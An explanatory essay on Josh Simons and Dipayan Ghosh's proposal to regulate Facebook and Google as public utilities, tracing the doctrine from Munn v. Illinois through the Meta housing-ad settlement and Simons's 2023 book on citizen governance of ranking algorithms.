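# Josh Simons's case for regulating Facebook and Google as public utilities

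## American public utility law and its revival for internet platforms, 1877 to early 2020

In August 2020 Josh Simons and Dipayan Ghosh proposed that the United States regulate Facebook and Google as public utilities, which are businesses, often privately owned, that have special legal duties to the public because people depend on what they control. They argued that the software the two companies use to rank posts, news and web pages had become part of the infrastructure of public debate, and that the companies should answer to the public for how it works.

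The proposal appeared in *Utilities for Democracy* (2020), a paper for the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington. Simons was then a doctoral student in government at Harvard. While recommending that Congress put Facebook under public control, he was also a visiting researcher on its Responsible AI team and, as a note on the last page discloses, a paid consultant to the company. According to his profile at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, he worked at Facebook part-time, trying to improve how it made difficult decisions about machine-learning systems. Ghosh, his co-author, had advised Facebook on privacy and public policy from 2015 to 2017 and had also been an economic adviser in the Obama White House. They state that Facebook had no role in producing or reviewing the paper.

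Google and Facebook both use software to decide the order in which people see content. When Simons or Ghosh searched Google for "home", there were about 23.8 billion websites it could return. Google estimates how relevant each is to the query and lists them in that order. One part of the estimate, PageRank, originally scored a page by the number and quality of the other pages that linked to it. Facebook ranks far fewer items, drawn from what a person's friends, groups and followed pages have posted. In 2013 the company put the average at about 1,500 items per user at any moment. Hundreds of machine-learning models each make a narrow prediction, such as the probability that a user will click on, like or share a particular post. The system combines these predictions into a ranking, and further models push down posts that probably break the company's rules, such as those on hate speech. People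 at Facebook choose what to predict and how to combine the results. Simons and Ghosh wanted the public to have some control over those choices, and they drew on a legal idea that came from a dispute about grain storage.

### Munn v. Illinois

In the 1870s, grain from seven or eight western states went through Chicago on its way to the Atlantic seaboard. It was stored in elevators, huge warehouses between the railway tracks and the harbour, where steam machinery lifted it from railcars into bins and later loaded it onto ships. Keeping each owner's grain separate had proved impossible, so inspectors graded it, warehouse operators mixed it, and each owner got a receipt for the same quantity of the same grade. In 1874, nine firms controlled Chicago's fourteen elevators. Every year they agreed on their storage rates and published them in the newspapers.

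In 1871, an Illinois statute capped the charge at two cents a bushel for the first thirty days and half a cent for each further fifteen days. Warehouse owners in large cities also had to take out a licence, post a $10,000 bond and offer the same published rates to everyone. The state's new constitution required owners to post sworn weekly statements of the grain they held and to let people with grain in store inspect the books. Munn & Scott, who ran the Northwestern Elevator, took out no licence and charged more than the cap. A Chicago court fined them $100, and they took the case to the U.S. Supreme Court.

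They objected mainly on the basis of the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids a state to deprive anyone of property without due process of law. They had built the elevator with their own money in 1862, nine years before the statute, and ran it as a private business. They argued that limiting what they could charge took part of their property. They added that even if the public was entitled to a reasonable price, judges rather than the legislature should decide what was reasonable.

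The Court ruled against the grain elevator operators on 1 March 1877, by seven votes to two, according to an introduction to the case from Oxford University Press. Chief Justice Morrison Waite argued that English and American legislatures had long set maximum charges for ferries, millers, bakers and innkeepers, and that until the Fourteenth Amendment nobody had supposed this necessarily deprived the owners of their property. He took the underlying principle from Lord Hale, a seventeenth-century English judge, who wrote that private property "affected with a public interest" stops being a purely private matter. Waite said this happens when an owner uses property in a way that makes it "of public consequence" and affects the community at large. He found that the elevators clearly met this test because they stood in the "gateway of commerce", took a toll on every bushel that passed, and might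 amount to a "virtual" monopoly. He added that an owner who disliked regulation could leave the business.

Waite held that the price was for legislatures to set, as it always had been. The question for the Court was "one of power, not of expediency", and people who thought a legislature had abused the power should turn to the polls. Justice Stephen Field, dissenting, called the principle subversive of the rights of private property.

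Waite's opinion does not separate two considerations, that the elevators mattered to the whole community and that they were hard to avoid. If the community's interest is enough by itself, the doctrine covers almost any large business, but if a bottleneck is also required, it covers few. Much of the later argument about what a public utility is, including the argument about Facebook, depends on which reading one accepts.

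### The broad concept of the Progressive Era

The U.S. Supreme Court soon applied the doctrine to railroads, and in Budd v. New York (1892) it reviewed Munn and reaffirmed it. Railroads were the easier case because they were already common carriers, businesses that must serve all comers without unfair discrimination. Others tried to extend the doctrine further. Simons and Ghosh quote Justice John Marshall Harlan, who in 1883 relied on Munn to argue that the public had rights in places of amusement, such as theatres. They do not mention that Harlan was dissenting, in a case where the majority struck down a federal ban on racial discrimination in such places. The passage shows how far a lawyer could stretch the doctrine, but it is rather poor evidence of how courts applied it.

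Writers of the early twentieth century took the broad reading. In 1911 the legal scholar Bruce Wyman set out the special law governing "public service corporations" in a work of 1,500 pages and more than 5,000 cases. In 1926 the economist John Maurice Clark surveyed a movement towards public control that covered electricity, telephones, irrigation, radio, air navigation, the Federal Reserve, labour legislation and public health. Simons and Ghosh treat this as a list of public utilities, but some of the items are not businesses, so it may be safer to read Clark as describing how far public control of the economy had spread. William Boyd's *Public Utility and the Low-Carbon Future* (2014), a law review article about electricity, also finds an earlier and broader concept of public utility among the reformers, lawyers and economists of this period.

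In 1934 Felix Frankfurter, a Harvard law professor who later joined the Supreme Court, and Henry M. Hart described the legal basis of public utility regulation in an encyclopaedia article. They wrote that American law had come to divide industry into "public" businesses, which were open to many kinds of control, and private ones, and that this division had made possible a remarkable degree of experiment in directing the economy. The Supreme Court rejected the division that same year.

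### Nebbia v. New York and the later narrow concept

The case concerned New York's control of milk prices. In 1932 the state's dairy farmers were selling below the cost of production, and the state set up a board to fix prices, which ordered shops to charge nine cents a quart. Nebbia, a Rochester grocer, charged a customer eighteen cents for two quarts, which was the required price, but included a loaf of bread worth five cents. A court convicted him of selling milk below the fixed price. He argued that a state could fix prices only in a business affected with a public interest, which he took to mean a public utility or a monopoly, and that a dairy was neither.

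The U.S. Supreme Court agreed with him about dairies but upheld the conviction. Justice Owen Roberts wrote that the businesses to which the phrase applies form "no closed class or category". Applying it to an industry means only that the state has adequate reason to control that industry for the public good. Roberts held that due process requires that a regulation not be arbitrary and that its means bear a real relation to its aim. He read Munn the same way. In his view, the Chicago elevator had been a "virtual monopoly" only in the sense that a large part of the public found it very inconvenient to go elsewhere. In a later case, the Court had upheld price control for grain elevators in North Dakota, where some six hundred stood along one railway line and competed strongly.

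Nebbia helps anyone who wants to regulate Facebook by removing the objection that Munn & Scott raised, because a state no longer has to prove monopoly or place a business in a special category before regulating it. But if businesses "affected with a public interest" include corner shops selling milk, the phrase cannot show that Facebook belongs with the railways. Nor does it determine what the rules should be. Illinois had set a maximum price to protect the elevators' customers, whereas New York set a minimum price to protect farmers, and customers paid more. Munn established that a legislature may regulate such businesses and left it to choose the rules. Simons and Ghosh rest their case on Munn and do not discuss Nebbia, so their paper gives the phrase more legal significance than it has had in constitutional law since 1934. Roberts also allowed regulation only "in the absence of other constitutional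 restriction". For companies whose business is arranging other people's speech, the obvious restriction is the First Amendment, which did not come up in the cases about grain and milk.

The meaning of "public utility" in policy debates then narrowed for other reasons. Boyd traces the change to the late 1960s, and Simons and Ghosh blame an "overly economistic" view that has prevailed since the 1970s. On this view, the reason to treat a firm as a utility is that it is a natural monopoly, meaning that one firm can serve the market more cheaply than several, usually because of high fixed costs or economies of scale. Suppose laying water pipes under a town costs $100 million and connecting one more house costs almost nothing. One company can then supply the town for about $100 million, while two competitors would spend about $200 million to deliver the same water. To avoid this waste, the state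 lets one company have the market and controls its prices.

Simons and Ghosh add to this narrow test the requirement that the firm supply a public good, from which nobody can be excluded. That cannot be right as a description of utility law, since railways can turn away passengers without tickets and telephone companies can cut off customers who do not pay. The mistake does not undermine their main point. They take no firm position on whether Facebook and Google are natural monopolies, because they do not need one under the older concept.

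### How far the analogy holds

Classic utility regulation mainly controls prices and guarantees service. Neither measure fits the platforms well. Facebook and Google search are free to users, so a cap on user prices would have no effect. The platforms make their money from advertisers, who supply more than 98 per cent of Facebook's revenue by the figure Simons and Ghosh cite. A cap on advertising rates would help advertisers without changing what anyone sees. A duty to serve everybody would also change little for most people, who can already open an account or run a search. Critics mostly object to what happens to a post or page once it is on the platform.

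Non-discrimination is the more promising duty, and the more difficult one. For a grain elevator, it means charging everyone the same rate for wheat, and wheat of the same grade is interchangeable. News stories are not interchangeable, and the purpose of ranking is to treat them unequally, so a regulator who forbids unfair ranking has to define fair ranking. In *Common Carriage's Domain*, Christopher Yoo argues against basing net neutrality (the rule that internet providers carry all traffic alike) on common carriage. He lists commodity products and simple interfaces among the conditions under which common carriage has tended to succeed. A feed that differs for every user does not look much like a commodity.

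*Antitrust in 60 Seconds*, from the technology-industry blog Project DisCo, goes further and objects that nobody has ever understood utility regulation to cover search or social media. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because Waite faced the same one in 1877, when grain elevators were the new industry, and answered that the lack of a precedent did not matter.

Other parts of the old law carry over better. The Illinois constitution required sworn weekly statements and open books, and these transparency rules do not depend on a price. Facebook also resembles the elevators as a "virtual monopoly" in Roberts's loose sense, because a person who leaves it leaves their friends behind. The resemblance is less clear for Google search, since trying another search engine takes very little effort. On the whole, the analogy seems to support public oversight of the platforms more firmly than it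 supports any of the traditional tools, so anyone who uses it has to supply new tools.

### Rahman and Teachout

Others had proposed treating internet platforms as public utilities before Simons and Ghosh did. The Mercatus Center's *The Perils of Classifying Social Media Platforms as Public Utilities*, a critique of the idea, observes that for years the American argument about utilities and the internet had been about the companies that own the wires. Kevin Werbach (2011) argued that networked computing platforms can themselves function as public utilities. K. Sabeel Rahman, a law professor, did the most to develop the idea for Google, Facebook and Amazon.

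Rahman (2018), in *Regulating Informational Infrastructure*, argued that disputes over fake news and Amazon's treatment of publishers were symptoms of a deeper problem, private control of infrastructure. He distinguished three kinds of power. Roughly, transmission power is control over what flows through a network, gatekeeping power is control over access to it, and scoring power is control over the ratings others use to judge a person or business. A search ranking involves at least gatekeeping and scoring power.

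Nebbia had left open how to tell a utility from any other business that the state may regulate. Rahman (2018) addressed this problem in a companion essay, *Infrastructural Regulation and the New Utilities*, which proposed applying infrastructural regulation to goods marked by scale, necessity and vulnerability. The Chicago elevators would meet all three criteria because they were immense, the grain trade could not do without them, and farmers and shippers had little protection against their owners' power. For such goods, Rahman recommended more democratically accountable regulatory oversight, "firewalls" that separate one part of a firm's business from another, and public options, meaning publicly provided alternatives.

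In February 2020 Rahman and Zephyr Teachout, a law professor at Fordham, published a more pointed proposal through the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They wanted to ban essential infrastructure from making money from surveillance or targeted advertising. They argued that a company selling targeted advertisements earns more when it knows more about its users and when they stay longer, so its algorithms favour inflammatory posts, which keep people there. They asked readers to imagine a public library funded this way, which would track every page its visitors turned and put the most outrageous books by the door.

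The ban was also Rahman and Teachout's answer to the problem of price. They argued that utility law has long restricted how a company may earn its money, and that banning one source of revenue serves the same purpose as limiting fares. They expected the platforms to charge fees instead, and expected those fees to be modest: $55 billion of annual revenue spread over 2.2 billion Facebook users comes to $25 each. This assumes that everyone would pay, but each person who left would raise the fee for the rest or cut the company's income. Rahman and Teachout conceded that the real sums are more complicated. They also left open which parts of the companies should count as utilities, and how the rules would combine with breaking the companies up, which they also supported.

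Much of what Simons and Ghosh proposed six months later was therefore already in print, including the infrastructure argument, the return to the Progressive Era, the firewalls and the call for democratic oversight. But Rahman and Teachout hoped that changing the business model would spare regulators the difficult questions about which speech a platform should promote or remove. Simons and Ghosh thought those questions would remain under any business model, and they wanted ordinary citizens to help answer them.

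## The 2020 Brookings paper: ranking algorithms as infrastructure, and the duties that follow

Simons and Ghosh build their case in four steps, starting with the claim that ranking shapes public debate. By their figures, half of Americans got news from Facebook and about one in five from YouTube, which Google owns. People also rarely look far down a list. The first page of search results gets 95 per cent of the traffic, and the top result alone gets a third. The traffic figures come from marketing websites and probably overstate the effect of position, since the top result is often also the most relevant. But the argument requires only that an item's position affects how many people see it.

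Simons and Ghosh then argue that no ranking is neutral, because every design favours some interests and values over others. For example, someone has to define hate speech before a model can detect it and rank it lower. They write that several studies show Facebook's definition and detection of hate speech disproportionately burden African Americans, but they cite news stories from 2017, one of them about Facebook's human moderators. Their example of a conflict over values is clearer. In May 2020 President Trump wrote of the protests in Minneapolis that "when the looting starts, the shooting starts". Twitter hid the post for glorifying violence and Facebook left it up, each deciding a contested question about political speech by itself.

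In the third and most distinctive step, Simons and Ghosh argue that unilateral private control over so much of the infrastructure of debate is objectionable in a democracy, whatever the results. Even if Facebook's rules were excellent, the company could change them tomorrow and the public would have no say. The argument therefore does not depend on disputed evidence about whether Facebook polarises people. But it risks applying to newspapers too, since an owner has unilateral control over the front page, and few people want newspapers under public governance. Simons and Ghosh point out that editors at reputable papers follow professional standards, whereas the platforms set their own. The more important difference must be scale, so the argument still depends on how much of the infrastructure the companies control.

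Simons and Ghosh use a bad figure when they write that, by one measure, over 70 per cent of all internet traffic goes through websites that Facebook and Google own. The blogger André Staltz derived it in 2017 from the data of Parse.ly, an analytics company that tracks how readers reach its clients' websites, mostly those of publishers. Its data include a reader who finds a newspaper article through Google but not someone watching a film on Netflix. Senator Elizabeth Warren had already drawn criticism for using the figure in her presidential campaign, and Simons and Ghosh cite a rebuttal by Alec Stapp in their own endnote. They reply there that the companies' power over other sites can be measured in several ways, each with strengths and weaknesses, but this does not justify a claim about all internet traffic. Elsewhere they give better figures, which are also more relevant to an argument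 about public debate. Google search supplied just over half of the external traffic to news websites, and Facebook another 27 per cent.

The last step is a principle of public accountability, which holds that private powers shaping the basic terms of citizens' common life must answer to the public. Simons and Ghosh treat the doctrine of Munn v. Illinois as the legal expression of this principle and call Facebook and Google "utilities for democracy". The principle leaves open how the companies should answer to the public, and Simons and Ghosh want to combine antitrust law, changes to corporate governance and, above all, public utility regulation.

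### Antitrust and natural monopoly

Simons and Ghosh reject the view, common in 2020, that one must choose between breaking up the platforms and regulating them as utilities. Antitrust law protects competition, but many complaints about platforms concern discrimination, privacy or control over debate. If a court split Facebook into three competing networks, each of them would still decide in private how to rank its users' news.

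They nevertheless want stronger antitrust law, because competition also limits private power. They would lower the burden of proof on those who bring cases and have the authorities presume that an acquisition by a dominant platform harms competition unless the company shows otherwise. Antitrust and utility regulation overlap more than the word "complement" suggests. If the objection is to unilateral control, three networks are less objectionable than one, since a user who dislikes one ranking can move to another. Antitrust would therefore reduce the problem that utility regulation addresses, though probably not remove it.

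Simons and Ghosh note that more data improves predictions, which leads to better products and more revenue, and they want antitrust authorities to study how strong this effect is. But they do not commit to a view on whether Facebook and Google are natural monopolies.

Ghosh was less cautious when he spoke for himself. In the Columbia Journalism Review's *Can we make Facebook and Google “democratic utilities?”* (October 2020), he said that the two companies may well be natural monopolies, because a service becomes more useful as more people join it and smaller rivals may find these network effects insurmountable. Interviewed by Andy Fitch in *Their Understanding of Who We Are*, he compared Facebook to an electric grid and said, "It makes sense to have only one Facebook." This view is in tension with the joint paper. If one network serves everybody most cheaply, breaking it up is wasteful,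 and Ghosh told Fitch that a break-up might not be necessary. Simons and Ghosh could recommend both policies in the paper because they left open whether the companies are natural monopolies.

### Public values, and who sees which job ad

Simons and Ghosh propose four duties. The first is to respect certain public values: equal access, non-discrimination, public safety and consumer privacy. In some areas the companies would also have a positive duty to serve marginalised communities. They think the Federal Trade Commission, the main consumer protection agency, could impose many of these rules under its existing powers.

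They mainly use advertising to explain what the duty would change. Their example is p(click), a model's estimate of the probability that a given user will click on a given ad. If women have tended to click on ads for lower-paying jobs than men have, the model predicts that they will do so again, and the system shows them more of those ads.

In an invented example, two employers each bid $1 a click, one for a high-wage job and one for a low-wage job. Men click on the high-wage ad 3 per cent of the time and the low-wage ad 2 per cent of the time, and for women the rates are reversed. The platform ranks ads by expected revenue, which is the bid multiplied by the probability of a click. For a man, the high-wage ad is worth 3 cents a view and the low-wage ad 2 cents, so every man sees the high-wage ad and, by the same calculation, every woman sees the low-wage ad. Each 1,000 views bring 30 clicks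 and $30. If the platform instead showed the two ads equally often to each sex, 1,000 views would bring 15 clicks from one half and 10 from the other, for $25.

A modest difference in behaviour has become a complete separation in the ads men and women see. Two in every hundred women would have clicked on the high-wage ad, but no women see it, so the platform gathers no new data that might correct its estimate. Removing sex from the model's inputs may not help, because other facts about a user can predict the same clicks. Real auctions involve many more ads and limited budgets, so the separation is usually less complete.

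Simons and Ghosh would no longer permit this, and they accept that prohibiting it would cost revenue (a sixth of it, in the example). They would let the companies choose their own method but require them to explain to citizens and regulators how it promotes equity over time.

Their main evidence that this happens in practice was a Facebook experiment reported in *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2019). The researchers spent over $8,500 on ads to test whether the platform would skew an audience that the advertiser had left neutral. They advertised eleven types of job, from artificial intelligence developer to taxi driver, with five images for each. All the ads ran for 24 hours with the same target audience and bidding strategy. Because Facebook reported the sex of the people reached but not their race, the researchers built the audience from North Carolina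 voter records, taking white voters from one set of regions and Black voters from another, so that a viewer's location indicated their race.

The audience for the lumber job ads was over 90 per cent male and over 70 per cent white, while the audience for the janitor ads was over 65 per cent female and over 75 per cent Black. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 85 per cent female for supermarket cashier ads and 75 per cent Black for taxi driver ads. Since all the ads faced the same competition from other advertisers, Ali and colleagues concluded that Facebook's system was responding to the content of the ads.

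A further test suggested that the skew began with the system's predictions, before users had reacted. Ali and colleagues made stereotypically male and female pictures 98 per cent transparent, so that people saw a blank white square but the image data remained in the file. When they aimed these ads at all American adults, men made up roughly 60 per cent of the audience for the "male" squares and roughly 45 per cent for the "female" squares.

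This is strong evidence of skewed delivery on Facebook in 2019, but it does not quite establish the claim about pay, because the researchers did not compare high-wage and low-wage versions of the same job. They also found that an ad's budget can skew its delivery. The same ad reached an audience that was over 55 per cent male on a very low budget and under 45 per cent male on a high one, apparently because women cost more to reach. A platform could therefore correct p(click) perfectly and still show low-budget ads mostly to men.

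### The settlement over Meta's housing ads

When the US housing department accused Facebook of discrimination in 2019, the company replied that the department had no evidence that its ad delivery system contributed to any discrimination. The Justice Department took over the case and sued the company, by then renamed Meta, under the Fair Housing Act in June 2022. The parties settled at once. Reuters (2022) reported that Meta denied wrongdoing and paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the most the law allowed.

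The penalty was trivial for a company of Meta's size, but the other terms were significant. According to the Justice Department's summary of the case, Meta had to stop using a housing ad tool that found people similar to an advertiser's existing audience. It could not offer housing advertisers any targeting options that directly described or related to protected characteristics such as race and sex. It also had to build a new system to reduce skew in the delivery of housing ads.

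Meta named this the Variance Reduction System. Roy Austin (2023) described it for the company in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*. Once enough people have seen an ad, the system compares the demographic makeup of that group with that of everyone eligible to see the ad, and keeps adjusting delivery to narrow the gap. It estimates race from surnames and census statistics. The variance is roughly the share of views that would have to move from one group to another to close the gap. If the eligible audience is half men and half women, and 40 per cent of an ad's views go to men, the variance is 10 per cent.

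Meta's auction multiplies an advertiser's bid by the estimated probability that the user will act, then adds a score for the ad's quality. The new system makes its corrections by raising or lowering the bid for particular users. In the invented example, if the two ads were of equal quality, the system would have to multiply the high-wage ad's bid by slightly more than 1.5 for it to win a view from a woman, because $1.50 times 2 per cent equals the low-wage ad's 3 cents. Simons and Ghosh had wanted the companies to change completely how p(click) works, but Meta kept the estimate and offset its effects.

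In January 2023 the Justice Department announced that, by the end of the year, variance by sex had to be 10 per cent or less for 91.7 per cent of housing ads, and variance by estimated race had to be 10 per cent or less for 81.0 per cent. Guidehouse, the outside firm responsible for checking the results, verified twice in 2023 that Meta was meeting the standards then in force. Austin wrote that by October 2023 Meta had voluntarily extended the system to American job and credit ads.

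Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) reported the first independent test in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*. They ran 36 pairs of identical ads and declared one ad in each pair to be a housing ad, which switched the system on. In all 18 pairs that measured race, variance was above 10 per cent without the system and below 10 per cent with it. Variance by sex was already within 5 per cent for most ads. The researchers could not see Meta's target audience mix, so they estimated it from the average of the corrected ads. This makes the system look slightly more effective than it is, but the pattern is too consistent for that bias to explain it.

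With Meta's correction system on, ads reached 9.82 per cent fewer people on average, and the cost per person reached rose by 12.02 per cent. In the invented example the platform loses the money, but Imana and colleagues found that Meta passed the cost to advertisers, so fewer people saw the ads. They also tested splitting an ad's budget between demographic groups, which reached more people from every group than Meta's system did, at lower cost. Meta's voluntary extension of the system to employment and credit ads corrected less of the skew. The audience for a hair-product ad was 43–44 per cent Black when the ad was labelled as housing, 55–60 per cent when it was labelled as employment or credit, and 60–65 per cent with no correction.

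Imana and colleagues also found gaps in the terms. The targets count views rather than people, so an ad that 100 men each see once and one woman sees 100 times scores as perfectly balanced. The targets also count every ad equally, however many views it gets. Using the sizes of political ads as a guide, the researchers calculated that Meta could exempt the largest campaigns, leaving 78.9 per cent of all views uncorrected, and still meet the target for race. They did not show that Meta had done this.

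The agreement provided for court oversight until 27 June 2026, so Meta is no longer bound to meet the targets unless the parties or the court extended that oversight. *Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026), presented at a conference that same week, still described the system as operating. The settlement never applied to Google. Corpus and Koenecke studied Google search ads that a state agency ran in 2024 to promote help for small businesses, and found that the ads went disproportionately to users Google labelled male.

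All this supports Simons and Ghosh on one important point, that a government can make a platform change its ranking for the sake of equal treatment and outsiders can measure the effect. But the Justice Department did this with a 1968 civil rights statute, without treating Meta as a utility. The case was also unusually easy to define, because an advertiser chooses an eligible audience and a regulator can compare it with the people who saw the ad. News has no such baseline, since people disagree about who should see a story about immigration.

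### Transparency and firewalls

The second duty is targeted transparency, which gives each audience the information it can use. Simons and Ghosh would give citizens a plain account of how, and on what principles, the companies rank, spread and remove content, along with summary statistics on the results. They would not require the companies to publish source code, because citizens need to know what the systems do. Regulators could demand technical information, including the data used to train a model, the inputs it uses and the outcome it predicts. Academic and civil society researchers could check that the systems work as the companies claim, using anonymised datasets that regulators would vet before release.

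The housing settlement shows why the distinction matters. Guidehouse received aggregate figures that Meta had prepared, which included no information on costs, and it could do little to check them. Imana and colleagues discovered the rise in costs only by buying ads, whereas a regulator with the powers that Simons and Ghosh describe could have asked Meta for the cost data.

The third duty is to build firewalls between the advertising business and the people who govern public debate on the platform. The model is the newspaper, where editors are supposed to judge stories without regard to advertisers. Simons and Ghosh admit in a note that there are valid concerns about how well this works at newspapers. It would be harder at Facebook because, as they explain in another note, the advertising system estimates an ad's value relative to the post a user would otherwise see, so ads and posts are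 ranked against each other in the same calculation. Separating the departments would change neither that calculation nor the company's interest in keeping people on the site. Rahman and Teachout had proposed to tackle that interest directly by banning targeted advertising.

Simons and Ghosh draw the principles behind the firewalls from the Radio Act of 1927, under which broadcasters received licences on condition that they served "the public interest, convenience, and necessity". They add that the government can in some cases withdraw a broadcaster's rights for failing to do so. The Act is a precedent for requiring a media company to serve the public, but a weak one for internal firewalls. Its sanction also does not carry over to Facebook, which does not need a licence to run a website the way a radio station needs one to use a frequency.

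Simons and Ghosh consider the fourth duty, democratic governance, the most important. It would require the companies to give citizens a part in decisions about their algorithms.

### Enforcement and the cost of compliance

These duties are vague enough that a company's lawyers could dispute what they require. Simons and Ghosh do not define non-discrimination in ranking or say how much skew is too much. They call for new regulatory authorities but do not say who would run them, what penalties they could impose or how a company could appeal. They expect the duties to require an act of Congress and leave its exact form to future research.

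They reply that the vagueness is partly deliberate. Technology changes quickly, so they want a statute with room for adjustment, and they want regulators to examine how a company designs its algorithms as well as what the algorithms produce. That is reasonable for a first proposal. Still, the Justice Department could hold Meta to its promise because the agreement contained percentages, dates and a named reviewer, and a duty to promote "justice and equity over time" would give a judge much less to measure compliance against.

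Another objection is that regulation protects the companies it aims to control. The writer Cory Doctorow, whom CJR quoted alongside Simons and Ghosh, favours regulating large technology companies but argues that rules with high compliance costs mostly help monopolies, because they can afford the expense and new firms can't. He was discussing technology regulation in general, including European hate speech laws, rather than this proposal. Market liberals often go further and argue that utility status itself shelters a firm, since a government that supervises one provider has an interest in keeping it in business. Ghosh's remarks to Fitch give this argument some support. He said that in the historical bargain with the railway and electricity companies, the public grants the monopoly and then regulates it heavily.

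This objection applies less to the joint paper. Simons and Ghosh would impose the duties on Facebook and Google, so a small rival would not have to pay for audits or firewalls, and their stricter merger rules would make it harder for either company to buy that rival. But they set no threshold, in users or revenue, at which a growing company would become a utility, so a new social network could not tell when the duties would begin to apply to it.

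## The 2023 book: giving citizens a part in governing the platforms

The fourth duty, democratic governance, became the centre of Simons's later work on the platforms. In his Harvard dissertation, *Algorithms for the People* (2021), he brought together the debates about discrimination by machine-learning systems and about the regulation of Facebook and Google, which he thought scholars too often kept apart. His 2023 book of the same title follows the same plan, with early chapters that work towards an ideal of political equality. In chapters 5 to 8, Simons turns to the companies that rank the content of public debate and concludes that citizens should help to govern them.

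### Political equality

*A More Equal Future?* (Simons and Frankel, 2022), a paper based on the book, begins with Aristotle's rule that like cases should be treated alike and unlike cases in proportion to their unlikeness. The rule does not settle which likenesses count, and in a democracy citizens argue about that in public. Political equality is the rule applied to power, and it means that every citizen should be able to take part in public life as an equal. Athens chose office-holders by lot from those it counted as citizens, and modern democracies give each adult one vote. Simons and Frankel follow the political theorist Danielle Allen in asking for more, because people with equal votes can still have very unequal influence.

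Simons and Frankel return to the job ads and imagine that women in a city keep seeing ads for worse-paid work. These women may earn less, lose the healthcare that comes with better jobs, and vote less often, which would reduce their influence over local decisions. Each step is plausible, but the example is hypothetical, and Simons and Frankel do not measure these effects.

The ideal is meant to resolve a conflict within discrimination law between anti-classification, which requires a decision-maker to ignore traits such as race and sex, and anti-subordination, which forbids a decision-maker to entrench one group's power over another. A shop sign that bars Black customers violates both principles. But they require opposite choices if an engineer finds that the best way to narrow a gap in job ads is to include sex in the model. Simons and Frankel argue that American law forbids the engineer's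 solution but that political equality justifies it.

The housing settlement complicates their account of the law. Meta's correction system uses sex and an estimate of race to decide which bids to change, and the Justice Department held the company to the results. But a settlement is not a precedent, so a company that did the same voluntarily might still face legal risk.

Simons and Frankel do not want to correct every inequality. A baker's refusal to make a wedding cake for a gay couple may be an egregious wrong, but it does not obviously stop the couple from taking part in politics. Poor access to housing or jobs might. They therefore base an institution's duties more on how much control it has over what people need to function as citizens than on whether it is public or private. A platform that distributes housing ads would have heavier duties than a website that recommends sofas.

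These "positive equality duties" extend a British rule that public bodies must give due regard to equality. Companies in certain sectors would have to assess a system's effects on different groups, compare alternative designs and take reasonable steps to address disparities. The philosopher Lily Hu, reviewing the book in Boston Review (2024), reports that Simons would put such duties into an AI Equality Act covering all institutions that use predictive tools. These institutions would have to show that they had made reasonable efforts to avoid compounding social inequalities and, in some contexts, to reduce them. Simons and the barrister Helen Mountfield had earlier proposed a British forerunner, an Accountability for Algorithms Act, in Prospect magazine.

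Simons and Frankel would leave enforcement either to existing American agencies with new powers or to a new AI Platform Agency, which could demand a company's equality assessments and the data needed to check them. Facebook and Google might have to assess every major system and submit the reports periodically, while a start-up might complete one evaluation a year and keep it. This would spare small rivals some of the cost, although they set no threshold for the lighter requirements.

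### Infrastructural power

A regulator can enforce equality duties for job ads by comparing what different groups see, but news has no such baseline. For public debate, Simons therefore relies on a second idea, infrastructural power, which is the power a company has from controlling something that social, economic and political life depends on.

Simons and Ghosh had already suggested analysing a company's power by asking what infrastructure it controls, what people use that infrastructure for, and who becomes vulnerable when a single owner controls it. By this test, the power of the Chicago grain elevator owners was mainly economic. Facebook controls ranking systems that people use to follow the news, organise and persuade each other. A newspaper or campaign group can lose much of its audience when the company changes a ranking model. People who have never opened an account are affected too,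 since they live under governments that Facebook's users help to elect.

Simons's central charge is that the companies exercise their power alone, with neither "meaningful economic competition nor effective democratic oversight" to restrain them (p. 135, quoted in Thomas Klikauer's *Review of Josh Simons' Book "Algorithms for the People"*). The claim about competition is factual and could become false if people moved to other platforms. The book's evidence for it is uneven. In another sentence Klikauer quotes, Simons repeats the figure of over 70 per cent of internet traffic, although he and Ghosh had cited a rebuttal of it in 2020.

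Klikauer mixes his own politics into his summary, so it needs careful reading. Simons writes that machine-learning models favour some interests and values over others, and Klikauer adds "profits over people" and a list of other examples. He also takes Simons's remedy to be state regulation. According to Hu, Simons thinks state regulation would not go far enough, and her reading fits the Brookings paper better.

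### Why Simons wants more than a regulator

Simons and Ghosh had observed that people largely agree a railway should carry many passengers efficiently and fairly, and a regulator can pursue that aim on everyone's behalf. But people disagree about what a news ranking should do. Somebody has to decide, for example, whether to show people what interests them or what they would rather avoid, and expertise does not settle that choice.

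According to Hu, Simons argues in the book that letting state-appointed regulators make this choice would be too great a threat to political equality. For example, if a president appointed the people who decide how widely news spreads, the president's critics would depend on those appointees to reach an audience. Simons therefore proposes "democratic utilities", in which citizens would help design the infrastructure through new forms of participation.

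The argument is persuasive against a regulator with wide discretion over ranking, but less so against regulators in general. In Britain, an appointed body, Ofcom, enforces impartiality rules for broadcast news. Narrow rules, independent appointments and court appeals can all limit what officials do. Simons's better point is that somebody must first write the rules, and that citizens have as good a claim to do so as officials or executives.

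### Citizen juries and monthly mini-publics

Simons and Ghosh give the most detailed account of how citizens would take part in their Brookings paper, which proposes citizen juries to judge questions of ranking and moderation. Some juries would sit regularly and help design high-stakes moderation algorithms, such as a model that detects hate speech. Regulators could also require a company to assemble larger juries occasionally to consider more fundamental questions, including political advertising.

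Mini-publics would meet every month, each on a single issue, and would mainly inform decision-makers. Members would identify the harms that worry them most and look for definitions of those harms that most people can accept. Federal regulators and company executives would agree on the agendas, and the organisers could record and publish the discussions. Other writers usually treat a citizen jury as one kind of mini-public, so the two bodies differ in Simons's proposal mostly in their tasks.

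Simons and Ghosh do not specify how many people would take part or how organisers would choose them. According to newDemocracy's *The wisdom of small crowds* (2021), organisers of juries usually select 12 to 24 people at random, stratifying the draw so that the group resembles the population, and the jurors typically deliberate for three to eight days.

A weakness of small juries on hate speech is that they may include no one from the minority affected. If a minority makes up 2 per cent of the population, a random jury of 24 has about a 62 per cent chance of including none of its members. With 200 people the chance falls to about 2 per cent. Organisers can reserve seats, but only for a few characteristics at a time, which is a reason to prefer larger panels for questions about minorities.

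### Political advertising as an example

In the autumn of 2020 Facebook made its own rules for political advertising. As CJR reported, it announced about five weeks before the presidential election that it would refuse ads that sought to delegitimise the result. The Brookings proposal would have given citizens a part in such decisions.

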